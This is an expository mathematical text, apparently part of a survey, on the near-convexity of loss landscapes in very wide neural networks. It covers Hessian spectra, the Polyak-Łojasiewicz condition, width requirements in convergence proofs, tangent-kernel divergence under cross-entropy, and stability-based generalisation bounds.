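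Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019) proved in *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* that deep networks with smooth nonlinearities have the same kind of spectrum. As the hidden layers grow wide, the largest eigenvalue of $S$ in absolute value tends to zero, but the sum of the squared eigenvalues tends to a finite limit that is generally positive until the errors vanish. They explain this by "a growing number of eigenvalues of shrinking intensity". In the example above, the sum of squares is 2 at every width, while the sum of fourth powers is $2/m$.

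They also proved that $G$ and $S$ act on nearly perpendicular directions in the limit. The eigenvalues of the Hessian are then roughly those of $G$ together with the small eigenvalues of $S$. For the squared loss, the eigenvalues of $G$ are those of $K/n$ and many zeros. Their 2019 experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 5,000 neurons and 256 images of handwritten digits, and averages over 250 networks agreed well with the formulas. $S$ hardly affects the largest eigenvalue. According to *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (2019), the top eigenvalues of the Hessian and the tangent kernel differ by an amount of order $1/m$ at the start of training. In the example the difference is 0.00005, or $1/(2m)$.

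Near-convexity depends on the scaling, just as laziness does. If we replace the factor $1/\sqrt m$ by the mean-field factor $1/m$ and make the steps $m$ times larger to keep training at the same speed, then relative to the new step size the eigenvalue of $G$ is still 2, but those of $S$ are $\pm1$ instead of $\pm0.01$. The Hessian has 9,999 eigenvalues of $-1$, and extra width does not bring them closer to zero. For deep networks, Jacot and colleagues likewise find that this change multiplies $S$ by the square root of the width and leaves $G$ unchanged. They suggest that a dominant $S$ may characterise training outside the lazy regime.

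### No convex neighbourhood around an exact fit

When the network fits every example exactly, the errors are zero, so $S = 0$ and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. But convexity requires the Hessian to have no negative eigenvalue throughout a region, and some errors become nonzero as soon as the weights leave the set of exact fits.

If the output in the example is $1+s$ for nonzero $s$, $S$ has $m$ eigenvalues of $-|s|/\sqrt m$, and $G$ can cancel at most one of them. With two or more neurons, the loss therefore curves downwards in some direction at every point that is not an exact fit. The derivative of the logistic loss is never zero, so with that loss this happens at every point.

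Liu and colleagues give a local version of the earlier argument about curved solution sets, which applies to over-parameterised models in general. If the loss were convex in a ball around an exact fit, the surface of exact fits would have to be flat inside that ball.

The example shows the curvature of the surface. When weights of $\pm1$ give the output 1, 5,050 of the products $a_i b_i$ are positive and 4,950 are negative. Suppose we multiply $a_i$ by $e^{0.01}$ and divide $b_i$ by the same number in every pair with a positive product. The weight vector moves a distance of about 1, but the products don't change, so the fit is still exact. The opposite change gives another exact fit, about 2 away from the first. Halfway between these two fits, each of the changed pairs has a product of $\cosh^2(0.01) \approx 1.0001$, which makes the output 1.005 and the loss 0.000013. The loss is zero at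 both fits but positive between them, so it is not convex, although the violation is tiny at this width. Smaller factors give the same result in any neighbourhood of the original weights.

Liu and colleagues also prove local non-convexity from the Hessian. Their proposition concerns an exact fit $\theta^*$ at which the second-derivative matrix $\nabla^2 f_k$ of at least one output has rank greater than $2n$. They also ask that the first derivatives of the outputs do not all vanish there, which is enough with one example but not with more. Take two outputs $x$ and $\|z\|^2$, where $z$ is a vector of five parameters, and let both targets be zero. The printed conditions hold at the origin, but the squared loss is proportional to $x^2 + \|z\|^4$, which is convex. The proposition holds if the tangent kernel matrix at $\theta^*$ is invertible, and the proof is then short:

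1. Because the kernel matrix is invertible, the outputs can be moved independently of each other by small changes to the parameters. There are therefore points arbitrarily close to $\theta^*$ where output $k$ has a small error $s$, of either sign, and all other errors are zero.
2. $\nabla^2 f_k$ has more than $2n$ non-zero eigenvalues, so more than $n$ of them share a sign. This remains true close to $\theta^*$. Choose the sign of $s$ so that $s\nabla^2 f_k$ has more than $n$ negative eigenvalues.
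3. $G$ has rank at most $n$, so it is zero along some direction in the space spanned by the corresponding eigenvectors. Along that direction the loss curves downwards.

Wide networks meet the rank condition easily. In the network above, $\nabla^2 f$ has rank $2m$. In a two-layer network with one input number, a smooth nonlinearity and fixed output weights, $\nabla^2 f$ is a diagonal matrix of rank $m$, unless $\sigma''$ is zero at some neurons. More than $2n$ neurons are therefore generally enough.

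ReLU networks with fixed output weights are an exception, because the second derivatives of their output with respect to the trained weights are zero wherever they exist. As long as no neuron switches on or off for any training example, the output is affine in the weights and the loss is convex. So if the network fits the data exactly and no neuron is at its kink for any training example, the loss is convex in a neighbourhood of those weights, though the neighbourhood may be small. Training the output weights too makes the output depend on products of weights, so the loss is non-convex again.

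Models with fewer parameters than examples, by contrast, usually have isolated minima where the Hessian has only positive eigenvalues, so by continuity their loss is convex nearby. Adding enough parameters to fit every example destroys this local convexity. Liu and colleagues conclude that convexity is the wrong framework for over-parameterised models, which is right for exact convexity. In a network of large width $m$, though, the negative curvature near a solution is small, because it is the product of the small remaining error and a second derivative of the network's output, which is of order $1/\sqrt m$. The loss is therefore closest to convex near solutions, even though it is not exactly convex there.

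### The PL condition

Gradient descent can converge quickly without convexity if the gradient is large wherever the loss is high. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition states this as

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\|^2 \ge \mu\,\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}^*\big)$$

for some $\mu > 0$, where $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible loss. Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz published it independently in 1963. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026), in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, look back on the 2016 article in which they gave it this name. Under the condition, every stationary point is a global minimum, but the minimisers may form a curved valley. Every least-squares problem satisfies it, including over-parameterised ones that are not strongly convex.

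In practice, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is usually unknown. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, points out that over-parameterised models can avoid this difficulty because they can usually reach zero loss. Setting $\mathcal{L}^* = 0$ gives a condition we can check at a single point.

For the squared loss, this version follows from the tangent kernel. Let $J$ be the matrix with rows $\nabla f_i^\top$, so that $K = JJ^\top$, and let $r$ be the vector of errors. The loss is $\|r\|^2/(2n)$ and its gradient is $J^\top r/n$, so

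$$\tfrac12\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2 = \frac{r^\top K r}{2n^2} \ge \frac{\lambda_{\min}(K)}{n}\cdot\frac{\|r\|^2}{2n} = \frac{\lambda_{\min}(K)}{n}\,\mathcal{L}.$$

The PL constant is therefore the smallest eigenvalue of $K/n$. It is positive only if the gradients of the $n$ outputs are linearly independent, which requires at least $n$ parameters.

The kernel matrix changes little where second derivatives are small. Liu and colleagues show that if every eigenvalue of every $\nabla^2 f_i$ is at most $h$ in absolute value in the ball of radius $R$ around the start, then $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ falls by at most $2M\sqrt n\,Rh$ in that ball, where $M$ is a Lipschitz constant for the vector of outputs. For the example with $R = 1$, this gives $\lambda_{\min}(K) \ge 1.9715$, and the exact minimum over the ball is 1.9718. So the PL condition holds in the ball with $\mu = 1.97$, although the Hessian has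 thousands of negative eigenvalues at every point there that is not an exact fit.

To see that the condition is enough for training, take steps of size $\eta$ no larger than one over the largest curvature. Each step then lowers the loss by at least $\frac\eta2\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2$, and hence

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta\mu)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_t).$$

This is exponential convergence to zero loss, and the argument doesn't use convexity. It does require the weights to stay where the PL condition holds. Under gradient flow, the same condition limits the length of the path to $\sqrt{2\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)/\mu}$. In the example this is 0.71, less than the ball's radius of 1, so the weights cannot leave the ball. The ball must therefore contain an exact fit, and training finds one. For finite steps, the theorem of Liu and colleagues requires a ball of radius about 1.46.

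The PL condition cannot hold everywhere for this network, because at the origin, where all weights are zero, the gradient is zero but the loss is $\frac12$. The starting weights are 141 away from the origin, and training moves them by less than 1. Karimi and colleagues note that ordinary neural networks also fail the global condition because they have stationary points that are not global minima.

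They also list weaknesses of the condition. The constant $\mu$ can be so small that, for any realistic number of steps, the exponential rate is slower than the $1/T$ rate for convex functions. Unlike convexity, the PL condition is not always preserved when two functions are added. The condition alone is also not enough for Nesterov's accelerated method to achieve its faster rate.

The derivation from the kernel also fails for the logistic loss. At an output of 5 with the label $+1$, the loss and the size of its derivative are both about 0.0067, so the squared gradient is about 0.0067 times the kernel times the loss. The factor of 0.0067 shrinks toward zero as the output grows, so no fixed $\mu$ works all the way down to zero loss.

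The PL condition still has a lot in common with strong convexity. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) includes a proof that under this condition the loss grows at least in proportion to the squared distance to the nearest minimiser. *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (Rebjock and Boumal, 2023) proves the converse close to a minimum of a twice continuously differentiable function. The condition therefore rules out valleys with very flat sides but allows a flat floor. *Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality is essentially no more general than strong convexity* (Ben Nejma, 2025) shows that if a smooth function satisfies the condition on the whole space and its set of minimisers is bounded, it has only one minimiser and is strongly convex around it. Curved valleys are possible only if they run off to infinity, as the exact fits in the example do, or if the condition holds only in a limited region,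 as it does for neural networks.

Near-convexity and the PL condition do not imply each other. The product $ab$, a model of width 1, satisfies the PL condition near the fit $(1,1)$, although its second derivatives are not small. A wide network trained on two copies of the same input with different labels has a nearly convex loss, but its kernel matrix is singular and it cannot reach zero loss, so it fails the PL condition with $\mathcal{L}^* = 0$.

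### Restoring convexity with a penalty

Weak convexity becomes real convexity if training includes a penalty on distance from the starting weights,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \frac\beta2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2,$$

where $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty and not a smoothness constant. The penalty adds $\beta$ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. If $\beta$ exceeds the bound $\epsilon$ on the negative curvature in a ball, the penalised loss is strongly convex there, with constant at least $\beta - \epsilon$.

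In the example, $\epsilon$ is the output error divided by $\sqrt m$. As long as the error is at most 1, a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ is enough if the width $m$ is above 100. With 10,000 neurons, the penalty raises the eigenvalues of $-0.01$ to $0.09$.

The error can exceed 1 in a ball around the starting weights, so a proof needs a larger width. Gradient descent with small steps never raises the penalised loss above its initial value of $\frac12$. The penalty is therefore at most $\frac12$, which keeps the weights within $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ of their starting values. In this ball the output can be as low as about $-4.5$, so the error can reach about 5.5, which gives $\epsilon = 0.055$ at a width of 10,000. The penalised loss is then strongly convex throughout the ball with constant 0.045. Every global minimiser must also lie in the ball, so there is exactly one, and gradient descent converges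 to it at the exponential rate for strongly convex functions. The same argument works for any width above about 3,100.

With the logistic loss, the penalised loss in this example is strongly convex on the whole space if $\beta > 1/\sqrt m$, because the derivative of the logistic loss is always smaller than 1 in absolute value and the network's second derivatives are the same everywhere. For deeper networks, the bound on second derivatives that Liu and colleagues use grows with the radius $R$ of the ball, like $R^{3L}/\sqrt m$ for $L$ hidden layers, up to logarithmic factors. With three hidden layers, doubling the radius multiplies the bound by 512, and compensating for that takes about 260,000 times the width.

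The penalty that restores convexity also worsens the fit. In the linearised model with the squared loss, it leaves a fraction $\beta/(\lambda+\beta)$ of the error along each eigenvector of $K/n$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$. In the example, $\lambda = 2$, so $\beta = 0.1$ leaves about 5% of the error and the output ends near 0.95. A component with eigenvalue 0.001 would keep 99% of its error. To restore convexity without spoiling the fit, the penalty must therefore be larger than $\epsilon$ but much smaller than $\lambda_{\min}$, the smallest eigenvalue of $K/n$. Since $\epsilon$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, this is possible only if the width $m$ is large compared with $1/\lambda_{\min}^2$.

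Ordinary weight decay, $\frac\beta2\|\theta\|^2$, adds the same amount to the Hessian but pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards their starting values. In the example, $\|\theta\|^2$ is at least $2\sqrt m\,|f|$, so the penalty for an output $f$ is at least $\beta\sqrt m\,|f|$, while moving the output from 0 to $f$ lowers the squared loss by less than $|f|$. If $\beta > 1/\sqrt m$, which is also the condition for convexity at the origin, the regularized loss is smallest when every weight is zero, so the trained network outputs 0.

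## How do proofs of successful training use near-convexity?

The loss of a very wide network is only nearly convex, and only around its starting weights, so the guarantees for convex functions do not apply directly. A proof that training succeeds needs a property weaker than convexity that still forces the loss down, and it must show that the weights stay where this property holds. Papers from 2018 and 2019 use three such properties: a tangent kernel whose eigenvalues stay positive, a gradient that stays large while the loss is high, and weights that move closer to a good solution near the start. The distance argument is the closest to the standard proofs for convex functions.

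### Keeping the tangent kernel positive

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, studied the two-layer ReLU network $f = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x)$ with the squared loss. The inner weights $w_j$ start as random Gaussian vectors, and training changes only them. The output weights $a_j$ are random signs, and every input has length 1. If $f_t$ is the vector of outputs on the training data, gradient flow gives

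$$\frac{d}{dt}\|f_t - y\|^2 = -\frac2n\,(f_t-y)^\top K_t\,(f_t-y) \le -\frac{2\lambda_{\min}(K_t)}{n}\,\|f_t-y\|^2.$$

Let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix, which is positive if no two inputs are parallel. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of $K_t$ stays above $\lambda/2$, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t/n}$. The proof that it does stay there has four steps:

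1. At the start, each entry of the kernel matrix is an average over $m$ random neurons. If the network is wide enough, the matrix is close to its limit and its smallest eigenvalue is at least $3\lambda/4$.
2. The kernel of this network depends on the inner weights only through which neurons are active on which examples. A neuron can switch on or off for an example only if its weight vector moves further than the size of its initial score $w_j^\top x_i$. These scores are standard Gaussian numbers, so if no weight vector moves further than $R$, only a fraction of about $0.8R$ of the neurons can switch on a given example. The smallest eigenvalue therefore stays above $\lambda/2$ if $R$ is a small multiple of $\delta\lambda/n^2$, where $\delta$ is the probability that the random start is a bad one.
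3. While the eigenvalue stays above $\lambda/2$, the error shrinks exponentially, so each weight vector travels only a finite distance, at most $2\sqrt n\,\|f_0-y\|/(\lambda\sqrt m)$. The initial error is usually of order $\sqrt n$, which makes this distance of order $n/(\lambda\sqrt m)$.
4. Suppose the width is large enough that this distance is smaller than $R$. For a weight vector to travel as far as $R$, there would have to be a first time when this happens. But step 3 applies up to that time and keeps the distance below $R$, so it never happens.

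Making $n/(\lambda\sqrt m)$ smaller than $\lambda/n^2$ requires a width $m$ of order $n^6/\lambda^4$. Including the dependence on $\delta$, the theorem requires $m$ of order $n^6/(\lambda^4\delta^3)$. For 100 examples, the factor $n^6$ alone is a trillion.

The argument uses convexity only in the squared loss, which is strongly convex as a function of the network's outputs. When the kernel is positive, this ensures that gradient descent on the weights reduces the loss. Du and colleagues call this a "strong convexity-like property". It is a PL condition, as described in the previous section, and the proof does not use the Hessian. The required width does not depend on the target loss, whereas an earlier proof for cross-entropy by Yuanzhi Li and Yingyu Liang required a width that grows polynomially with one over the target error.

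### "Almost convex" as a bound on the gradient

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extended such results to deep ReLU networks. They assume that any two training inputs are at least a distance $\phi$ apart. Their abstract describes the loss around a random start as "almost-convex and semi-smooth", but the theorem behind "almost convex" is a lower bound on the gradient. For a network with one output and the squared loss, averaged over examples, it becomes

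$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\|^2 \ge c\,\frac{\phi\,m}{n^3}\,\mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

for some constant $c > 0$ and all weights close enough to the start. (The factor $m$ appears because the network has no $1/\sqrt m$ scaling, and the step size shrinks like $1/m$ to compensate.)

This is another PL condition. It rules out saddles and poor local minima near the start, but it does not limit how negative the curvature can be. "Almost convex" therefore describes how gradient descent behaves rather than the shape of the loss.

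Smoothness would guarantee that a small gradient descent step lowers the loss, but a ReLU network has kinks. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove a substitute, in which a step $v$ changes the loss by at most $\nabla\mathcal{L}^\top v$, plus a multiple of $\|v\|^2$, plus a multiple of $\|v\|\sqrt{\mathcal{L}}$. The bound for smooth functions lacks the last term, whose effect shrinks relative to the quadratic term as the network gets wider. Together with a lower bound on the size of the gradient, this gives exponential convergence for the squared loss.

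The convexity of the loss in the outputs still affects the speed of training. For a smooth loss that is convex in the outputs, the number of steps to accuracy $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon$, as it does for a smooth convex problem. If the loss satisfies a PL condition in the outputs, the number grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. If the loss has neither property, the theorem guarantees only a point with a small gradient. The required width is an unoptimised polynomial in $n$, $L$ and $1/\phi$.

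### The distance to a nearby solution

The standard proofs for convex functions compare the current parameters with a minimiser. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) and *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019) instead compare them with a reference point $\bar\theta$, which can be any low-loss parameter setting near the initial one. Training need not end at $\bar\theta$.

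Take the logistic loss $\ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z_i = y_i f(\theta_t; x_i)$ is positive if the network classifies example $i$ correctly. Let $\bar z_i$ be the same quantity at $\bar\theta$. The derivation has five steps:

1. Expand the squared distance after one step of gradient descent:
$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\bar\theta\|^2 = \|\theta_t-\bar\theta\|^2 - 2\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)^\top(\theta_t-\bar\theta) + \eta^2\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\|^2.$$
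This holds for any differentiable loss. The distance shrinks if the middle term outweighs the last one.
2. By the chain rule, $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)^\top(\theta_t-\bar\theta)$ is the average over examples of $\ell'(z_i)\,y_i\nabla f_i^\top(\theta_t-\bar\theta)$. For a model that is affine in the parameters, $y_i\nabla f_i^\top(\theta_t-\bar\theta)$ would equal $z_i-\bar z_i$. For a nearly linear network, suppose it differs from this by at most $\rho$.
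3. The loss is convex in $z$, so $\ell'(z_i)(z_i-\bar z_i) \ge \ell(z_i)-\ell(\bar z_i)$. The average in step 2 is therefore at least $\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)-\mathcal{L}(\bar\theta)$, minus $\rho$ times the average of $|\ell'(z_i)|$.
4. The logistic loss satisfies $|\ell'(z)| \le \ell(z)$, so the error from step 3 is at most $\rho\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$.
5. If no output gradient $\nabla f_i$ is longer than $G$, then $\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|$ is at most $G$ times the average of $|\ell'(z_i)|$. Since $|\ell'|$ is below both 1 and $\ell$, it follows that $\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\|^2 \le G^2\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$.

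Substituting these bounds into step 1 gives

$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\bar\theta\|^2 \le \|\theta_t-\bar\theta\|^2 - \eta\,(2-2\rho-\eta G^2)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_t) + 2\eta\,\mathcal{L}(\bar\theta).$$

If $\rho \le \frac14$ and $\eta \le 1/(2G^2)$, the bracket is at least 1, so

$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\bar\theta\|^2 \le \|\theta_t-\bar\theta\|^2 - \eta\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_t) + 2\eta\,\mathcal{L}(\bar\theta).$$

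Each step therefore brings the weights closer to $\bar\theta$ as long as their loss is more than twice the loss at $\bar\theta$. Let $D$ be the distance from $\theta_0$ to $\bar\theta$. Adding up $T$ steps shows that

$$\frac1T\sum_{t<T}\mathcal{L}(\theta_t) \le \frac{D^2}{\eta T} + 2\mathcal{L}(\bar\theta).$$

After $T = D^2/(\eta\mathcal{L}(\bar\theta))$ steps, the average loss is at most three times the loss at $\bar\theta$. The same inequality implies that the weights stay within $\sqrt3\,D$ of $\bar\theta$ during those steps, and so within about $2.7D$ of the start. The network therefore has to be nearly linear only within that distance of the start.

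Step 4 makes modest widths possible. Without it, the error $\rho$ would add to the bound on the loss, so it would have to be as small as the target loss. For deep ReLU networks, the known bound on $\rho$ falls only like $m^{-1/6}$ in the width $m$. If every other factor were 1, reaching a loss of 0.01 with an additive error would require a width of $10^{12}$, while step 4 needs only $\rho = \frac14$, which requires a width of 4,096 for any target loss. Step 4 does not work for the squared loss, whose derivative can be much larger than its value. At an output error of 0.01, the derivative is 0.01 but the value is 0.00005, so a linearisation error can outweigh the remaining loss.

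Ji and Telgarsky avoid $\rho$ for two-layer ReLU networks with fixed output weights. Multiplying all the inner weights by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, which implies $f(\theta;x) = \nabla f(\theta;x)^\top\theta$. They therefore compare the network with the linear model $\nabla f(\theta_t;x)^\top\theta$, recomputed at each step from the current weights $\theta_t$. This makes step 2 exact, but they have to show that $\bar\theta$ has a low loss under every one of these linear models, which is true as long as few neurons switch on or off.

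The doubling property fails when several layers are trained. Chen and colleagues instead use the approximate version, which also works for deep networks. They measure the loss of $\bar\theta$ with the network linearised at $\theta_0$, which adds a second $\rho$ to the error.

### How wide does the network have to be?

The reference-point argument needs a low-loss solution close to the start, and whether one exists depends on the data. Ji and Telgarsky assume that the linearised model separates the two classes with a margin $\gamma > 0$. More precisely, it must be possible to assign each possible starting weight vector a direction of length at most 1, such that moving all neurons in their directions by a total distance $D$ raises every $z_i$ by about $\gamma D$ in a wide network. The scores at the start are at most $\sqrt{2\ln(4n/\delta)}$ in size, and the logistic loss falls exponentially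 in $z$. A distance of

$$D = \frac4\gamma\Big(\sqrt{2\ln(4n/\delta)} + \ln(4/\varepsilon)\Big)$$

is therefore enough to bring the loss at $\bar\theta$ well below a target $\varepsilon$. Their theorem then guarantees an average training loss of at most $\varepsilon$ within $2D^2/(\eta\varepsilon)$ steps for any step size up to 1, if the width is at least $4096\,D^2/\gamma^6$.

The width depends on $n$ and $\varepsilon$ only through logarithms, but the constants are huge. The margin $\gamma$ is at most $\frac12$, because a random neuron is active on a given input only half the time. Even with $\gamma = \frac12$, $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$ and 1,000 examples, the theorem requires about 2.1 billion neurons, and with a million examples it requires about 2.5 billion. In the bound of Du and colleagues, the same increase in data multiplies the width by at least $10^{18}$.

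When the margin $\gamma$ is small, the required width can again grow polynomially with $n$. Ji and Telgarsky show that if the labels are random, the margin is at most $1/\sqrt{20n}$ with probability 0.9. The required width grows like $1/\gamma^8$, so in this case it grows at least like $n^4$. The margin can be much larger for structured data. In one of their examples, the label depends on which of the first two input coordinates is non-zero, and the other $d-2$ coordinates are noise. The margin is then at least $1/(60d)$, although the dataset can contain up to $2^d$ points.

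The same example shows that some dependence on the margin is unavoidable. If the width is below about $\sqrt d/4$, the linearised model fails to separate four particular points for at least half of all random starts. For $d = 1{,}000$, this lower limit is about 8 neurons, while the theorem's upper bound, with the margin $1/(60d)$, is more than $10^{38}$.

| Proof | Network and loss | Assumption on the data | Required width, up to constants and logarithms of $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$ |
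|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Two layers, squared loss | No two inputs parallel | $n^6/(\lambda^4\delta^3)$ |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | $L$ layers, several losses | Inputs at least $\phi$ apart | Unspecified polynomial in $n$, $L$, $1/\phi$ |
| Ji and Telgarsky | Two layers, logistic loss | Margin $\gamma$ | $1/\gamma^8$ |
| Chen and colleagues | $L$ layers, logistic loss | Margin $\gamma$ on nearly all examples | $L^{22}/\gamma^8$ |
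| Chen and colleagues | $L$ layers, logistic loss | Inputs with different labels at least $\phi$ apart | $L^{22}n^{12}/\phi^4$ |

Much of the fall in required width therefore comes from a stronger assumption about the data. Without a margin, Chen and colleagues need the width to grow like $n^{12}$, because a reference point that fits arbitrary labels lies much further from the initial weights. For five layers, their depth factor is $5^{22}$, or about $2.4\times10^{15}$. Their small 2019 experiment suggests that far narrower networks are enough. They trained five-layer networks on between 100 and 10,000 images from two classes of CIFAR-10, and the smallest width that fitted every label grew only like a power of $\log n$. No theorem of this kind comes close to covering the widths used in practice.

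### Why cross-entropy leaves the lazy regime

With the squared loss, a wide network can stay lazy however long it trains, because its weights move only a finite distance. Du and colleagues show that their kernel matrix stays within order $1/\sqrt m$ of its starting value at all times, whereas the original theorem of Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler covers only a fixed training time.

With cross-entropy and hard labels, which give each example one class with certainty, the loss can approach zero only if the scores grow without limit, so the weights have to keep moving. The wide linear network of the previous section, $f = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_i a_ib_i$, shows what this does to the kernel. From the balanced start used there, gradient flow on any loss gives exactly

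$$K = 2\sqrt{1 + f^2/m}.$$

With the squared loss, the score $f$ stops at its target. With the logistic loss and the label $+1$, $f$ and the kernel $K$ grow forever at every width, but extremely slowly, because the gradient shrinks like $e^{-f}$. At a width of 10,000, $f$ reaches 10 after a training time of about 11,000, when the loss is 0.00005 and $K$ has changed by half a percent. Reaching $f = 100$ takes a training time of about $10^{43}$, by which point $K$ has grown by 41%.

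Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that deep networks cannot stay lazy forever either. They consider fully connected and residual ReLU networks trained by gradient flow on cross-entropy with two classes. If $K$ is the infinite-width kernel and $\lambda$ again the smallest eigenvalue of its matrix on the training data, there are inputs $x$ and $x'$ with

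$$\sup_{t\ge0}\,|K_t(x,x')-K(x,x')| \ge \frac{\lambda}{2n^2}.$$

The right-hand side does not contain the width, so widening the network cannot make the largest drift of the kernel arbitrarily small. The proof is by contradiction. If the kernel always stayed closer to its limit than this bound, its smallest eigenvalue would stay positive. Training would then fit every label with growing confidence, and the scores would go to infinity. Because of the structure of these networks, the kernel would also go to infinity, which contradicts the assumption.

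In their experiments, the kernel kept growing. One network, with four layers of width 500, was trained for 100,000 epochs (passes through the data) to tell odd from even handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset. The kernel values at the three images they tracked drifted further and further from their initial values. They leave open whether the kernel tends to infinity, and how fast.

Yu and colleagues' theorem rules out using the infinite-width kernel to predict the end result of unlimited training on hard labels. Their conclusion that NTK theory does not apply to classification is too strong if it is meant to cover training that stops. Their theorem fixes the width and lets the training time go to infinity, whereas Ji and Telgarsky fix a target loss and then choose a width large enough to reach it. As the linear example shows, a network can reach a very low loss long before its kernel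 has changed noticeably.

### Keeping classifiers lazy

Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, found two ways to keep a classifier lazy however long it trains. In both, the softmax is part of the loss, because only the kernel of the raw scores can stay constant. Applying the softmax to the linearised scores still gives accurate probabilities.

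The first way is to add the penalty $\frac\beta2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ that restored convexity in the previous section. The loss must be convex in the scores, with a bounded gradient wherever it is no higher than at the start. Cross-entropy satisfies both conditions, even with hard labels. For smooth nonlinearities and gradient flow, Plenk and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the scores of the network and of its linearised model differ by at most

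$$C\,\frac{(\log m)^c}{\sqrt m}$$

at all times and on all inputs in a bounded region. Here $C$ does not depend on the width, and $c$ depends only on the architecture.

Their proof uses near-convexity directly. Once the network is wide enough, the penalty outweighs the small negative curvature around the start, so every eigenvalue of the Hessian there is at least $\beta/2$. The gradient's norm then shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\beta t/2}$, up to the choice of time unit, so the weights move only a finite distance. The bound on that distance grows like $1/\beta$, so a weaker penalty needs a wider network. In the linear example with $\beta = 0.01$, the score settles at about 3.9, giving the correct class a probability of 98%.

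Convexity in the scores is necessary here. Plenk and colleagues give an example with the squared error on a probability, which is not convex in the score. The target probability is 0.5, the initial score is 5.5 and $\beta = 0.01$. The penalised loss then has minima at scores of about 0.98 and 5.24, with a maximum between them. Gradient flow stops at 5.24, where the predicted probability is still above 99%.

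The second way needs no penalty, but every class must have a positive target probability on every example. Label smoothing, a common practice, ensures this by replacing a target of 1 with, for instance, 0.9 and sharing the rest among the other classes. With two classes and a target of 0.9, the best score is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ instead of infinity, so the scores no longer diverge. If one class's score is fixed at zero, the error bound is the same as with the penalty. If no score is fixed, the bound holds for the scores minus their average, which determine the probabilities.

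This guarantee can require an extremely wide network. The proof uses a PL condition for the loss as a function of the scores, with constant $\frac12e^{-C_0/p}$, where $p$ is the smallest target probability and $C_0$ bounds the total loss at the start. The required width grows as this constant shrinks. For $p = 0.1$ and $C_0 = 1$ the constant is about 0.00002, and for $p = 0.01$ with the same $C_0$ it is about $10^{-44}$.

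The experiments of Plenk and colleagues are consistent with this. On a three-class toy problem modelled on that of Liu, Zhu and Belkin, the kernel of the scores again stayed constant, while the kernel of the probabilities did not. When they repeated the odd-or-even MNIST task with hard labels and no penalty, the kernel again diverged. With label smoothing, it settled at values clearly different from its initial ones. With the penalty at $\beta = 0.01$, it hardly changed, even in fairly narrow networks.

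## How do generalisation bounds use near-convexity?

A very wide network can reach a low training loss even on random labels, so a low training loss alone doesn't guarantee a low test loss, which is the expected loss on new data. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the gap between the two. Near-convexity helps to prove such bounds because it limits how much any single training example can change the trained model, and because it lets mathematicians treat the network as a linear model whose parameters have moved only a short distance from their initial values.

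### Replacing one example

Suppose we train a model on $n$ examples, replace one of them, and train again from the same start. The algorithm is uniformly stable with constant $s$ if, for every test example, the expected losses of the two trained models differ by at most $s$. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) adapted an argument by Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff to show that the expected gap between test and training loss is then at most $s$.

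The proof swaps a new example $z$ for one of the training examples. The swapped dataset contains $z$, so by relabelling the examples, the expected loss on $z$ of a model trained on it equals the expected training loss. If the model is trained on the original dataset instead, $z$ is unseen data, and the expected loss on it is the expected test loss. The two datasets differ in one example, so these two losses differ by at most $s$.

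A lookup table that stores every training label and outputs 0 elsewhere is unstable. With labels of $\pm1$, the squared loss and inputs that never repeat, its training loss is 0 and its test loss is ½. Replacing a training example raises the loss on the original example from 0 to ½, so $s$ is at least ½ for any $n$.

### Why convexity keeps two runs together

Let $\theta$ and $\phi$ be the parameters of two runs of stochastic gradient descent whose datasets differ in one example. Both runs visit the examples in the same order. When they take a step on an example that they share, the difference between them becomes

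$$\theta' - \phi' = (I - \eta H)(\theta - \phi),$$

where $H$ is the average Hessian of that example's loss along the line segment from $\phi$ to $\theta$. If the loss is convex and $\beta$-smooth, the eigenvalues of $H$ lie between 0 and $\beta$. For any step size up to $2/\beta$, the eigenvalues of $I - \eta H$ then lie between $-1$ and 1, so the step cannot push the runs apart.

Only the replaced example can separate them. The runs draw it with probability $1/n$ at each step, and if the loss is $G$-Lipschitz, each run then moves by at most $\eta G$. After $T$ steps the expected distance is therefore at most $2G\eta T/n$, and the gap is at most

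$$\frac{2G^2\eta T}{n}.$$

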